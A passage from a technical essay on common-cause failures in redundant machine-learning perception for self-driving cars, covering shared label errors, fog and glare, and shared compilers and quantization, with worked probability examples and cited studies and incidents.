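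If a wrong labelling rule led annotators to assign every 70 km/h sign to the 20 km/h class, far fewer than 30% of the labels would be wrong, but all seven networks would probably learn the error and vote for it. Random deletion also differs from a real coverage gap because it leaves some examples of every common kind. The experiment therefore supports using different architectures against scattered faults, but it didn't test a shared labelling rule or a shared coverage gap. Chan and colleagues also assumed that the test labels were correct.

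### When the test labels are wrong too

A wrong labelling rule is most dangerous when the test labels follow it too. Suppose a test contains 100,000 pedestrians, of whom 2,000 are partly hidden behind parked cars, and the rule omits such pedestrians from both the training and the test labels. Two networks miss the same 1,800 of them. Among the other 98,000 pedestrians, each network independently misses 1%, so both miss about 10.

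The networks fail together on 1,810 of 100,000 pedestrians, or 1.8%. The test records 10 joint failures among 98,000 labelled pedestrians, or 0.01%, which is about 180 times too low. The fitted beta factor should be about 65%, but the test gives zero. If the team then tries a network trained under a better labelling rule, and it finds 1,900 of the hidden people, the test counts each one as a false alarm, so the team might reject the network that would have protected the system.

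Results on KITTI suggest that something similar happens in practice. Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors against both the original and the new labels. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that penalises missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes.

| Detector | Trained on KITTI's original labels | Score on original labels | Score on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
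| RT-DETR | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLO-World | No | 19.9 | 24.4 |

The three detectors trained on KITTI's labels have different designs, but all lost more than half of their score on the new labels. Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, which search for any class that a user names in text, scored higher on the new labels, probably because some of their apparent false alarms were real objects. Small objects and "don't care" regions may account for much of the change. The study didn't count how many objects the detectors missed together, but a joint test with the original labels could not have counted misses of unlabelled objects.

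Random errors in test labels bias the result the other way. Suppose two channels each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, independently, so both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. The test has 100,000 labelled pedestrians, but 500 of the labels mark places where nobody is visible. Both channels correctly report nothing there, and the test counts 500 joint failures, a rate of 5,000 per million instead of one. Each channel appears to miss about 600 pedestrians in total, so the fitted beta factor is 83%, even though the channels have no shared cause of failure.

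*AutoVDC* (2025), which presents a tool for cleaning image labels, found boxes in KITTI around objects almost completely hidden from the camera. These boxes may be valid for the three-dimensional data, but any two camera networks scored against them would appear to miss the same objects.

The team can remove these false joint failures by reviewing all 500. That review would not reveal the people hidden behind parked cars, because the test recorded no failure for them. Reviewing only the joint failures therefore corrects errors that make the system look too dangerous but leaves those that make it look too safe, so the team also needs to check a sample of scenes in which both channels apparently succeeded.

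### Could wrong labels explain the confident joint errors?

Wrong test labels are unlikely to explain why the letter networks' errors were correlated across the whole test, though they may be one reason the correlation was almost perfect among the most confidently classified letters. In the scoring, a wrong label acts like a shared cause that always fails both channels. If the networks' real errors were independent, about 6.3% of the letters and about 25% of the CIFAR-10 photographs would need wrong labels to produce the observed joint failures. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in only 0.54% of CIFAR-10's test labels and 0.15% of MNIST's. They did not audit EMNIST, the extension of MNIST that contains the letters, but its error rate would have to be about 40 times MNIST's to explain the joint failures.

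Among the most certain letters, however, a few wrong labels could account for the highest correlations, but only if the networks made almost no separate errors. Each of the eight groups contained 8,200 letters, so at MNIST's error rate each would have about 12 wrong labels. If the networks made no other errors in a group, the correlation between their errors there would be exactly 1. If each also misread one letter that the other got right, the correlation would fall to 0.92.

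The audits suggest that wrong labels are only part of the explanation. People upheld the original label for 221 of the 275 CIFAR-10 photographs whose labels the model contradicted, and for 85 of 100 MNIST images, so the model was usually wrong in these disagreements. The share caused by label errors can differ for driving data. Penquitt and colleagues ranked detections without a matching label by the detector's confidence and chose the best cut-off. Of the detections above it, 57% in KITTI and 28% in Cityscapes pointed to real label errors. For the letters, people could find out how many of the confident joint errors come from wrong labels by relabelling them without seeing the original labels or the networks' answers.

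### Defences

A second team can break the coupling created by a shared labelling rule by writing its own rule for one channel, based on what the car must avoid rather than on the first team's instructions. The Waymo and nuImages rules show that separate teams can reach different decisions. The channels may still share recordings, annotators and any assumptions both teams made without noticing. Different rules also make the channels' outputs harder to compare, because one channel may outline the visible part of a van and the other the whole van when both are working properly.

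Developers have an incentive to remove differences in labelling rules. Liao and colleagues developed a method that converts one dataset's labels to another's style, and it improved average precision by 1.9 points on average. If a developer converted one redundant channel's labels to match the other's, the channels would again share a labelling rule.

Hiring a second vendor changes the annotators, and usually their training and tools. Both vendors still use the same recordings and written instructions, and they might use the same subcontractor. If they also correct bounding boxes proposed by the same model, annotators who tend to accept proposals could leave the same errors in both sets of labels. Having both vendors label a common sample is still useful, because their disagreements can show where the instructions are ambiguous.

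Re-annotating a random sample can quickly reveal a wrong labelling rule if the new annotators don't follow that rule. In the hidden-pedestrian example, where 2% of pedestrians are hidden, a sample of 150 pedestrians has a 95% chance of including at least one hidden pedestrian. Ruling out rare omissions takes a much larger sample. Even if reviewers find no omissions among 3,000 pedestrians, up to 0.1% of pedestrians could be unlabelled, and both channels might miss all of them.

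Choosing the sample with a model is cheaper but can miss labelling errors, because the predictions of a model that has learned the wrong rule will match the wrong labels. Careful re-annotation also misses objects. Penquitt and colleagues bought 5,000 hours of work from one provider, and the new KITTI labels still missed about 12% of visible objects. The original labels contained 849 boxes with no counterpart in the new ones, and reviewers judged 594 of them to be valid. More votes on each object's class would not have helped, because annotators voted only on objects that someone had marked in the first stage.

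Collecting separate data for each channel removes shared examples and shared gaps that come from one team's routes or seasons. Both datasets may still lack events that are rare or dangerous to record, such as a person lying in the road at night. They also use the same labelling rule and vendor unless the developer changes those too.

A developer who can afford only one independent set of labels should use it for the test data. The test set is usually smaller than the training set, and errors that both channels learned from their training labels would show up as joint failures. If the developer instead improved one channel's training labels and kept the old test labels, the test would count the improvement as false alarms.

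## Weather, light and sensor degradation

Fog, low sun, rain or a film of road salt can degrade two channels at once, even if their backbones, recordings and labels are unrelated, because both sense the same road in the same conditions. The effect on each channel depends partly on how its sensor works and partly on whether its network was trained on data recorded in similar conditions.

### How each condition reaches the sensors

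A camera relies on light already in the scene. In darkness it collects too little, so the image is noisy, or blurred if the exposure is longer. Low sun saturates part of the image, and light scattered inside the lens washes out much of the rest. A lidar supplies its own near-infrared light, so it works at night, though direct sun adds noise to its detector. A car's radar emits radio waves about 4 mm long, which work equally well in darkness and sunlight.

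Fog degrades cameras and lidars at the same time. Its droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and the sensor, so the object's contrast in a camera image falls by a factor of e^(−σd), where d is the distance and σ measures how strongly the fog scatters light. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its return falls by e^(−2σd), in addition to the usual loss with distance. Visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so σ is about 3 divided by the visibility. If visibility is 100 m, a pedestrian 50 m away keeps 22% of the normal contrast in the camera image and returns 5% of the normal laser light. This assumes that fog scatters infrared about as strongly as visible light, which is roughly true because most of the droplets are larger than either wavelength. The droplets are hundreds of times smaller than a radar's wavelength, so fog hardly weakens radar echoes.

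Raindrops are large enough to scatter radar too, and water on the radar's cover absorbs some of the signal. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* lists rain, snow, airborne dust, and dirt on a protective cover as conditions that can affect all three types of sensor.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Different types that share the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Saturation and flare | Some added noise | No effect | Camera and lidar, slightly |
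| Darkness | Noise or blur | Little effect | No effect | None |
| Fog | Lower contrast | Weaker returns | Little effect | Camera and lidar |
| Rain and spray | Drops on the lens | Weaker returns, false points | Water on the cover, unwanted echoes | All three |
| Snow and ice | Covered lens | Covered window, false points | Covered antenna | All three |
| Dust and smoke | Lower contrast | False points | Unwanted echoes | All three, radar usually least |
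| Dirt on the cover | Blind spots | Blocked beams | Weaker signal | All three |

Two cameras share every weakness in the table. Sensors behind a shared cover can also fail together, because one splash of mud can block a camera and the lidar next to it. Sensors elsewhere on the car may not help, since a clean lidar at the back can't detect a pedestrian in front. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, therefore check whether a design keeps enough sensing in each direction as well as overall.

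Misalignment and timing faults can also affect several channels. A lidar turned by one degree places an object 50 m away almost 0.9 m to the side, and a delay of 0.1 seconds at 20 metres per second causes a position error of 2 m. If each channel can brake on its own, the unaffected one may still respond correctly. But if the vehicle acts only when both report an object in the same place, one displaced report can stop it from acting on a correct one. If both sensors share a mounting bracket that bends by two degrees, they displace an object 50 m away by about 1.7 m in the same direction, so comparing them does not reveal the fault. An error in a shared clock can have the same effect.

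### Clear air and fog

Suppose that 5% of demands occur in fog. Each of two channels fails on 20% of those and on 0.01% of the rest, and the channels fail independently within each condition. Each one's overall failure probability is

0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.0001 = 1.01%.

The probability that both fail is

0.05 × 0.2² + 0.95 × 0.0001² = 0.20%.

The channels fail together about twenty times as often as the 0.0102% that multiplying their overall failure probabilities would give. Because 99% of each channel's failures happen in fog, one channel's failure makes fog very likely, and in fog the other channel fails one time in five. This is the effect of varying difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model, with weather causing the variation. It also fits the shock models, with fog as a shock that occurs on 5% of demands and makes each channel fail with probability 0.2.

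| Change to the example | Both fail, per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| Neither channel ever fails in clear air | 2,000 |
| Each channel fails on 10% of foggy demands instead of 20% | 500 |
| Fog occurs on 10% of demands instead of 5% | 4,000 |
| One channel fails on 1% of foggy demands, like a good radar | 100 |
| A quarter of the fog is dense; each channel fails on 80% of demands there and on none in thin fog | 8,000 |

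Further improvement in clear air does not help here. The last row shows how much the result depends on assuming that failures within fog are independent. That assumption is hard to defend for a camera and a lidar because both lose signal as the fog thickens.

Fog also lasts, so joint failures cluster. An average of 2,000 joint failures per million demands can't be applied to every day, because the rate is almost zero on a clear day and 4% on a foggy one. A foggy drive with 30 demands would have a 71% chance of at least one joint failure, even if failures were independent within the fog. The chance on a clear drive of the same length would be about one in three million.

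Some reliability models cannot represent weather disabling several sensors simultaneously. *Overall Markov diagram design and simulation example for scalable safety analysis* (Häring, Mopuru and colleagues, 2023) models a vehicle with two cameras, two lidars, two radars and two satellite-positioning receivers. Only one component can fail or recover at each step, so a snowstorm in the model can't disable both cameras at once. The sensor simulation doesn't include information about the environment, though the paper refers to an extended version that does. To deal with shared causes, Häring and colleagues recommend adding sensors that are not sensitive to the critical cause, such as rain or snowfall.

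Ferreira and Fallahi score how well each sensor works in each condition and combine the scores with the formula 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). Two sensors that each score 0.8 in fog then score 0.96 together. They state that the formula is not a probability model, although it looks like a calculation for independent channels, and that analysts must model correlated degradation separately. Reading 0.96 as a 4% chance of joint failure would assume that the sensors fail independently, an assumption they reject.

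### When the network degrades with the sensor

A learned channel can fail in fog even if its sensor has recorded enough information. Unusual weather tends to be rare in training data, and developers may make it rarer by recording mostly on fine days. If 0.5% of 100,000 recorded pedestrians appear in fog, the network learns from 500 foggy examples, perhaps recorded on only a few mornings. The data from a camera and a radar on the same recording vehicle share that gap. The radar's echoes may be usable in wet snow, but its training data may include none of the unwanted echoes that wet snow produces.

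More training data reduces only the failures caused by the network. In a hypothetical example, fog leaves 8% of pedestrians with no usable trace in each sensor's data, and each network misses 13% of those its sensor did record. Each channel then fails on 20% of foggy demands, as before. The table shows the effect of adding foggy recordings until each network misses only 3%, assuming the networks' own errors are independent.

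| Which pedestrians the sensors lose | Both fail, per million demands, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated ones | 2,000 | 580 |
| The same ones | 4,800 | 4,000 |

If fog hides different pedestrians from each sensor, training on more recordings made in fog removes most joint failures. If it hides the same pedestrians from every sensor, the developer needs to add a sensor that works on a different principle or keep the car from driving in such fog.

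Labels made from camera images can undermine the benefit of adding radar. Annotators may leave out people hidden by fog, and a radar network trained on those labels learns to miss them too. Test labels made the same way would conceal the error, as in the example of people hidden behind parked cars. A developer can avoid this by testing with people or dummies whose positions are known from satellite positioning or a site survey, so that the labels don't depend on any sensor under test.

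### Sensor faults and their combinations

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* gives analysts a list of conditions to check. It sorts faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined faults. The accompanying toolkit has 94 routines that add the symptoms of a fault to recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each routine has four severity levels and can affect consecutive frames, and the toolkit labels every altered frame.

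The classification also shows that a common-cause analysis could miss weather, the most important shared cause, if it is limited to faults under ISO 26262, the vehicle standard on functional safety. That standard covers hardware, calibration and software faults but not fog, because a camera in fog is working as designed. Fog falls under ISO 21448, a companion standard on hazards that arise from the limits of working equipment.

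Five entries describe combinations, which the paper calls emergent and non-linear. In one, a worn lidar scanner in fog produces irregular, moving blind spots. In another, the camera and lidar are misaligned, and in fog the vehicle can no longer match their measurements. The simplest shock calculation adds up separate conditions on the assumption that they never overlap, which is false for these combinations. If 1% of vehicles have misaligned sensors and 5% of demands occur in fog, both conditions apply on 500 demands per million. If the combination always makes both channels fail, it adds 480 joint failures to the 2,000 in the fog example. An analyst therefore has to treat the combination as a separate condition.

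To test redundancy with the toolkit, a tester would need to add the same fog to the camera and lidar data at the same moment. The same severity level can be used for both only if the levels correspond physically. In the earlier example, fog that reduces contrast to 22% must reduce the lidar's return to 5% at the same distance. Developers who train both channels on simulated fog should keep some real fog data for testing, since both networks may learn the same mistakes from the simulation.

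The paper illustrates the faults it describes with data from Boreas, a set of recordings from a vehicle with a camera, a lidar and a radar. These examples show how each fault changes the data, but not how often a detector then misses an object.

Published failure rates are a poor substitute for testing the channels together in each type of weather. Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, derive one from a pedestrian detector that combined lidar and camera data. It was 99.16% accurate over 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds. They treat 99.16% as the probability of no failure in 267 seconds, which gives 0.114 failures per hour. But at that accuracy, about 67 frames were wrong. Even if all of them belonged to one incident, one incident in 267 seconds is about 13 per hour. The accuracy is also for the combined system, so we can't tell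 from it which errors the two sensors shared.

Richter and colleagues calculate their rate for weather, 0.0000235 per hour, by dividing the weather-related crashes in the United States in 2015 by all the hours driven that year, in good weather and bad. This is a crash rate for human drivers, and it provides neither of the two numbers needed for a shock model, which are the share of demands that occur in fog and a sensor's probability of failure in fog.

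### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating crashes of this kind involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that drives the car under a person's supervision. NHTSA opened the first stage of the investigation in October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). It followed four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian (*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*).

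In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall. The analysis concerns the system meant to recognise degraded visibility and alert the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports nine incidents, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, and six more under examination. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine.

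The case is still open. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Electrek, the request covers material related to an internal Tesla document whose title mentions radar. The request alone is not evidence of what the document contains. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the analysis as current and put its scope at 3,203,754 vehicles.

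These crashes are good evidence that reduced visibility can cause both a perception system and the monitor meant to protect it to fail. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's finding that FSD also lost track of or never detected a vehicle ahead in each of a further set of crashes found in Tesla's responses.

The crashes are much weaker evidence about redundancy. NHTSA describes FSD as a system that "relies exclusively on vision-based cameras", so in none of them did a radar or lidar channel succeed or fail alongside the cameras. Jalopnik argues that radar might have prevented some of the crashes, which is plausible for fog and glare, but its claim that such conditions have little effect on lidar is wrong for fog. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, but cars from before and after the change also ran different software, so comparing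 them would not isolate the effect of radar.

The crashes also can't provide a failure probability, because they exclude drives on which FSD handled fog successfully, and because NHTSA suspects that limits in Tesla's data led to under-reporting of crashes.

The supervising driver is a kind of second channel, but glare and fog impair human eyes as well as cameras. The driver may therefore be least able to take over just when it is necessary. A late alert makes this worse, because the driver then has to look up, find the hazard in poor visibility and brake within a second or two.

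### Restricting when the car may drive

A developer can also restrict self-driving to a permitted set of conditions, called the operational design domain. Ferreira and Fallahi review systems that monitor the domain's limits and switch to degraded operation before performance becomes unsafe. In the fog example, a perfect monitor that kept the car out of fog would remove nearly all joint failures, but it would also refuse 5% of demands.

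A real monitor misses some fog. If it recognises fog on 95% of foggy demands and its misses are unrelated to the channels' failures, joint failures fall from 2,000 to 100 per million demands. But a monitor with that detection rate still misses 2,500 foggy demands per million, and all 2,000 joint failures could be among them, in which case the monitor would bring no benefit. Its benefit depends on the share of joint failures for which it would have acted in time, and a developer can measure that share only on demands where both channels fail.

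A monitor that uses the same camera as a perception channel is more likely to approach that worst case. Dense fog can produce an image similar to that of an empty road under a grey sky, so a network that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog may also fail to detect the fog. The NHTSA crashes fit this pattern, although the published findings don't establish why the monitor failed. Some faults, such as complete saturation by the sun, are still easy to detect from the camera's own image.

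Other sources of information can make the monitor more independent. Fog reflects some laser light from close to the car, so a lidar can detect the fog itself. Richter and colleagues describe a Mercedes system that has a moisture sensor alongside its cameras, radars and lidar, though such a sensor cannot detect glare or dust. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* cites a method that uses radar as a fault-free reference for diagnosing camera and lidar faults. This is reasonable in fog but risky in slush, which can cover all three sensors. The same paper reports that the datasets used to train diagnostic networks contain plenty of bad weather but few hardware or software faults.

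Slowing down is a milder restriction than stopping, and it helps every channel. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 60 m to stop from 72 km/h and 20 m from 36 km/h. In fog with 100 m visibility, a pedestrian appears in a camera image with 17% of the normal contrast at 60 m and 55% at 20 m. The lidar receives 3% of its normal return from 60 m and 30% from 20 m.

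Neither restriction takes effect instantly. Glare at the end of a tunnel or a cloud of dust can appear without warning, and stopping from 72 km/h takes five seconds under the same assumptions. A vehicle that cannot rely on a person to take over must use its impaired channels to find a safe place to stop. Its developers therefore need to know how often the channels fail together in fog, even if they never intend the car to drive in it.

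## Shared compilers, quantization and runtimes

Developers usually evaluate a network in the framework they trained it in, such as PyTorch, but the car runs a converted version. Two channels with different sensors, backbones and training data may still use the same conversion tools and type of processor. A fault in those tools can affect both channels, and their training records would not show it.

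### From trained model to device

| Step | What happens | Fault that could alter two different networks |
|---|---|---|
| Export | A tool records the network's calculations as a graph of operations | It freezes a value that should change from frame to frame |
| Graph optimization | The compiler merges, reorders or removes operations | It removes an operation that the result depends on |
| Code generation | The compiler writes instructions for the chip | The instructions mishandle extreme values |
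| Quantization | A tool stores weights and activations (intermediate results) with fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16 or 32 | It sets the range of values from images without glare, so it cuts off the larger values that glare produces |
| Numerical libraries | Prewritten routines carry out the heavy calculations | A routine gives wrong results for one image size |
| Scheduling | The runtime decides when each calculation runs, and in what batch | An overloaded processor delays both outputs until it is too late to brake |

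Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, describe a small test model that should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on six successive calls. The compiled version reused an outdated graph and returned 5 on each of the last three calls. Two networks that track pedestrians across frames could both be affected by such a fault, and a test that runs each network only once would miss it. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a comparison of chips from several manufacturers, reports a library operation that gave three different outputs in 10,000 runs on the same input on AMD hardware but the same output every time on NVIDIA hardware.

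### Wrong results without a crash

A software crash is easy to notice, and the car can respond by going to a safe state, but a wrong result without a crash gives no such warning. Li and colleagues examined 138 compiler bugs that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them (41%), the compiled model gave wrong outputs without any error message. An earlier study that they cite found the same symptom in 26% of 575 bugs in other compilers. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 88 crashes, 7 timeouts and 28 wrong results (23%) for the stage that captures the graph. The true share of wrong results may be higher, since users notice and report crashes more easily.

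These counts are not failure probabilities, because many of the bugs need an unusual operation or setting that a pedestrian detector may never use, and the first test would reveal a fault that corrupted every output. Faults with a rare trigger are more likely to reach deployed vehicles. Of the 23 code-generation bugs that Li and colleagues studied, 13 appeared with extreme input values. If low sun produced such values in two cameras at once, both networks could fail on the same demand.

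### Differential testing

Differential testing looks for silent faults by running one model through several toolchains on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. One such tool found 72 bugs in TVM, ONNXRuntime, TensorRT and PyTorch, according to the survey *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024). The outputs rarely match exactly, because toolchains round intermediate results in different orders, so testers must choose a tolerance. *Effective Random Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2023) used a tolerance of 10% to avoid false positives, but that is wide enough to hide changes that would reverse a close decision.

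Five testing tools together found only 34% of the wrong-result bugs in Li and colleagues' benchmark, and none of those in graph capture. Toolchains can also share components. *TorchProbe* (2023) found two wrong-result bugs in Triton, a separately maintained compiler that PyTorch uses for GPU code. Two toolchains that both use Triton could produce the same wrong output.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, added statistical limits to this kind of comparison. They disturbed each image at random thousands of times and compared the compiled network's answers with those of the uncompiled original. In 817 of 840 checks, they concluded that compilation changed the answer on at most one disturbed image in 1,000. Four checks failed and 19 were inconclusive.

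They also reproduced two real faults in a tool that converts PyTorch models for NVIDIA's TensorRT. One fault used the value of the nearest pixel instead of interpolating smoothly between pixels, which changed 52 of a digit classifier's 10,000 predictions. The other corrupted part of an image transformer's calculations at 16-bit precision and changed 1,942 of its 10,000 predictions. This second fault changed nearly every prediction for inputs close to some images and none for inputs close to others.

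A fault in an operation that both channels use doesn't always make both fail. The wrong interpolation left more than 99% of the digit classifier's predictions unchanged. The researchers tested each fault on a single network, so the results don't show whether the same predictions would have changed in a second network.

### A compiler fault in production

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults of this kind that overlapped in a working service in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs its Claude language models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and offers them through its own service and Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

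| Fault | Models affected | Reach | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests from 5 August and 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Amazon's platform and under 0.0004% on Google's | Fix from 4 September, complete on 18 September |
| Wrong configuration on TPU servers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service only | 2 September |
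| Fault in the TPU compiler | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service only | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault affected few requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more to the wrong servers, and follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool in this period had at least one misrouted message. The configuration fault occasionally made unsuitable words likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

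The compiler fault had a longer history. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and other software picks one. The models calculated these probabilities at 16-bit precision, but by default the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, which removed that token from the candidates. Anthropic's engineers noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround.

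In late August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. A fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code worked correctly on CPUs. On TPUs the fault depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so a prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

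Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because the models often recover from isolated mistakes. The engineers first saw the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5. Users then reported problems with Opus 3 that were consistent with the same fault, and Anthropic added that model to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They replaced the approximate routine with an exact one and moved some operations to 32-bit precision.

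A single fault in shared code probably damaged the output of separately trained models. Different hardware limited its reach, since a TPU compiler has no effect on models that run on Trainium or NVIDIA chips. But that may not be why the fault didn't affect the cloud platforms. Anthropic doesn't say which chips each platform used, and the faulty changes may have gone only to its own servers. The routing fault did not depend on the type of chip, and it reached all three services. The account has no count of joint failures, because only one model answered each request, whereas redundant channels would all answer it.

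### How quantization changes individual answers

Quantization reduces numerical precision to save memory and time. It can change many individual answers while average accuracy stays about the same. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured this in two of Cloudflare's decision models, which choose one answer from a fixed set. These are the results for the larger model on 31,275 questions.

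| Quantized version | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

The Q4_K_M version changed 1,000 answers but got only six fewer questions right. Quantization didn't cause all the changes in the table. Running the unquantized model in a different runtime changed about 155 answers. On a subset of 2,400 questions, restarting a server with identical settings changed up to 22 answers, while quantization to NVFP4 changed 136.

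Most changes occurred where the model was already unsure. For the smaller model, 16% of questions had a leading answer with a probability below 0.7, and these accounted for 86% to 100% of the changes, depending on the version. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a formula for this pattern in reward models, which score texts so that software can choose the better one. Let m be the margin between two scores before quantization and σ the typical size of the disturbance. The probability that the choice changes is then

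Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A choice with a margin of half σ changes 31% of the time, and one with a margin of four σ about 0.003% of the time. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 89% of the changes had margins below two σ.

### When the failures overlap

A shared operation that returns nonsense on a certain kind of demand can make two networks fail, however differently their developers trained them. If the trigger reaches both networks on the same demand, nearly every failure from that fault is a joint failure, and the fault's beta factor approaches 1. If the trigger is a batch size, as in Anthropic's case, two networks that process different batches could fail at different times.

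Small numerical changes work differently, because they change each network's answers on its own borderline demands. Suppose 16% of demands are borderline for each network, and quantization changes each network's answer on 3% of all demands, all of them borderline. If the two sets of borderline demands are unrelated, both answers change on 900 demands per million. If the sets are identical and the changes are otherwise independent, both answers change on about 5,600 per million. The overlap in this example comes from the demands rather than the tool, so quantizing the second network with a different tool would not reduce it, though using more bits might.

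Blagojevich and Sunderland's counts don't show how many questions both models started getting wrong after quantization. The Q4_K_M version turned 527 right answers wrong in the smaller model and 436 in the larger one. By chance, about seven questions would be in both groups, but as many as 436 could be. A new error in one model also creates a joint failure if the other model was already wrong. The researchers released both models' outputs for every question, so anyone could count the overlap.

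*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) offers related evidence from small image classifiers, though it varied the number of weights rather than the number of bits. The smallest and largest networks in one family shared only 35% of the errors that either made, while networks of the same size with different random seeds shared 70%. Different architectures of similar size made more similar errors than one architecture at very different sizes. Shrinking two channels to fit the same chip might therefore make their errors more alike, but networks of similar size also tend to have similar accuracy, which itself raises the share of errors in common.

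No published study appears to have measured how often a shared compiler, quantization method or runtime makes two different networks fail on the same demand. An analyst who needs a beta factor for this cause has to either measure it, as described earlier for test data, or assume a value and state that it is assumed.

### Defences

Tool qualification makes a fault less likely, but the redundant components still share the tool. Under ISO's vehicle standard, developers judge whether a tool could introduce an error into the product and how likely they would be to detect it. Where detection is doubtful, they need further evidence that the tool is reliable, such as validation tests. That evidence applies to a particular version and use of the tool, and deep-learning compilers change often. Passing an existing test suite is also weak evidence. Li and colleagues' method found 23 new bugs that produced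 wrong results in recent versions of PyTorch's compiler, and PyTorch's developers marked 14 of them as high priority.

A second toolchain removes the coupling, provided that the two don't share a component such as Triton, but it may be less mature. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, describes faults that appeared only with real requests, after a start-up that looked healthy. Even so, adding a less reliable toolchain can reduce joint failures. Suppose two channels each fail independently on 1,000 demands per million, and a fault in their shared compiler makes both fail on another 10. They fail together about 11 times per million. If one channel moves to a separate toolchain that causes 500 failures per million of its own, joint failures fall to about 1.5 per million, as long as those 500 are unrelated to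 the other channel's failures. A two-out-of-two arrangement would not benefit in this way, because it fails whenever either channel does.

Comparing each compiled network with a reference implementation takes less work than an ordinary accuracy test because it needs no labels. If 3 million representative recordings showed no disagreements, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that compilation changes fewer than one answer in a million. During the comparison, the compiled network has to run on the car's own processor and at its normal batch size. In *ProCerDCL*, processing images singly instead of in batches of 256 changed 4 of 25,088 decisions for one network. The recordings also need to include borderline cases, because ordinary ones can miss a fault. When the researchers altered one layer's weights by 20% to imitate a compiler fault, only one of 1,000 ordinary predictions changed.

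A car could also make this comparison while driving. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) suggests using a cheaper, less precise accelerator to check the main one for large deviations. This could catch a routine that returns nonsense, but it could not identify a harmful borderline change, because the two accelerators would often disagree on close decisions even when both worked properly.

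For a redundant pair, the team can run both compiled networks and their reference versions on the same recordings. Compilation can create a joint failure only where it changes at least one channel's answer, so only those recordings need labels. If it changes each channel's answer on 1% of a million recordings, the team has to label at most 20,000 to count the joint failures it added.

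## Diversity by design and what it achieves

Using a second compiler or a second labelling company removes one shared cause each. Designers can also make the channels differ in kind by changing what one of them senses, which view it receives, what question it answers, or whether it learns. Such differences may protect against causes nobody has identified. Unlike training two networks to disagree, which reduced accuracy in the letter experiments, these changes don't push either channel away from correct answers.

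### Four ways to make channels differ

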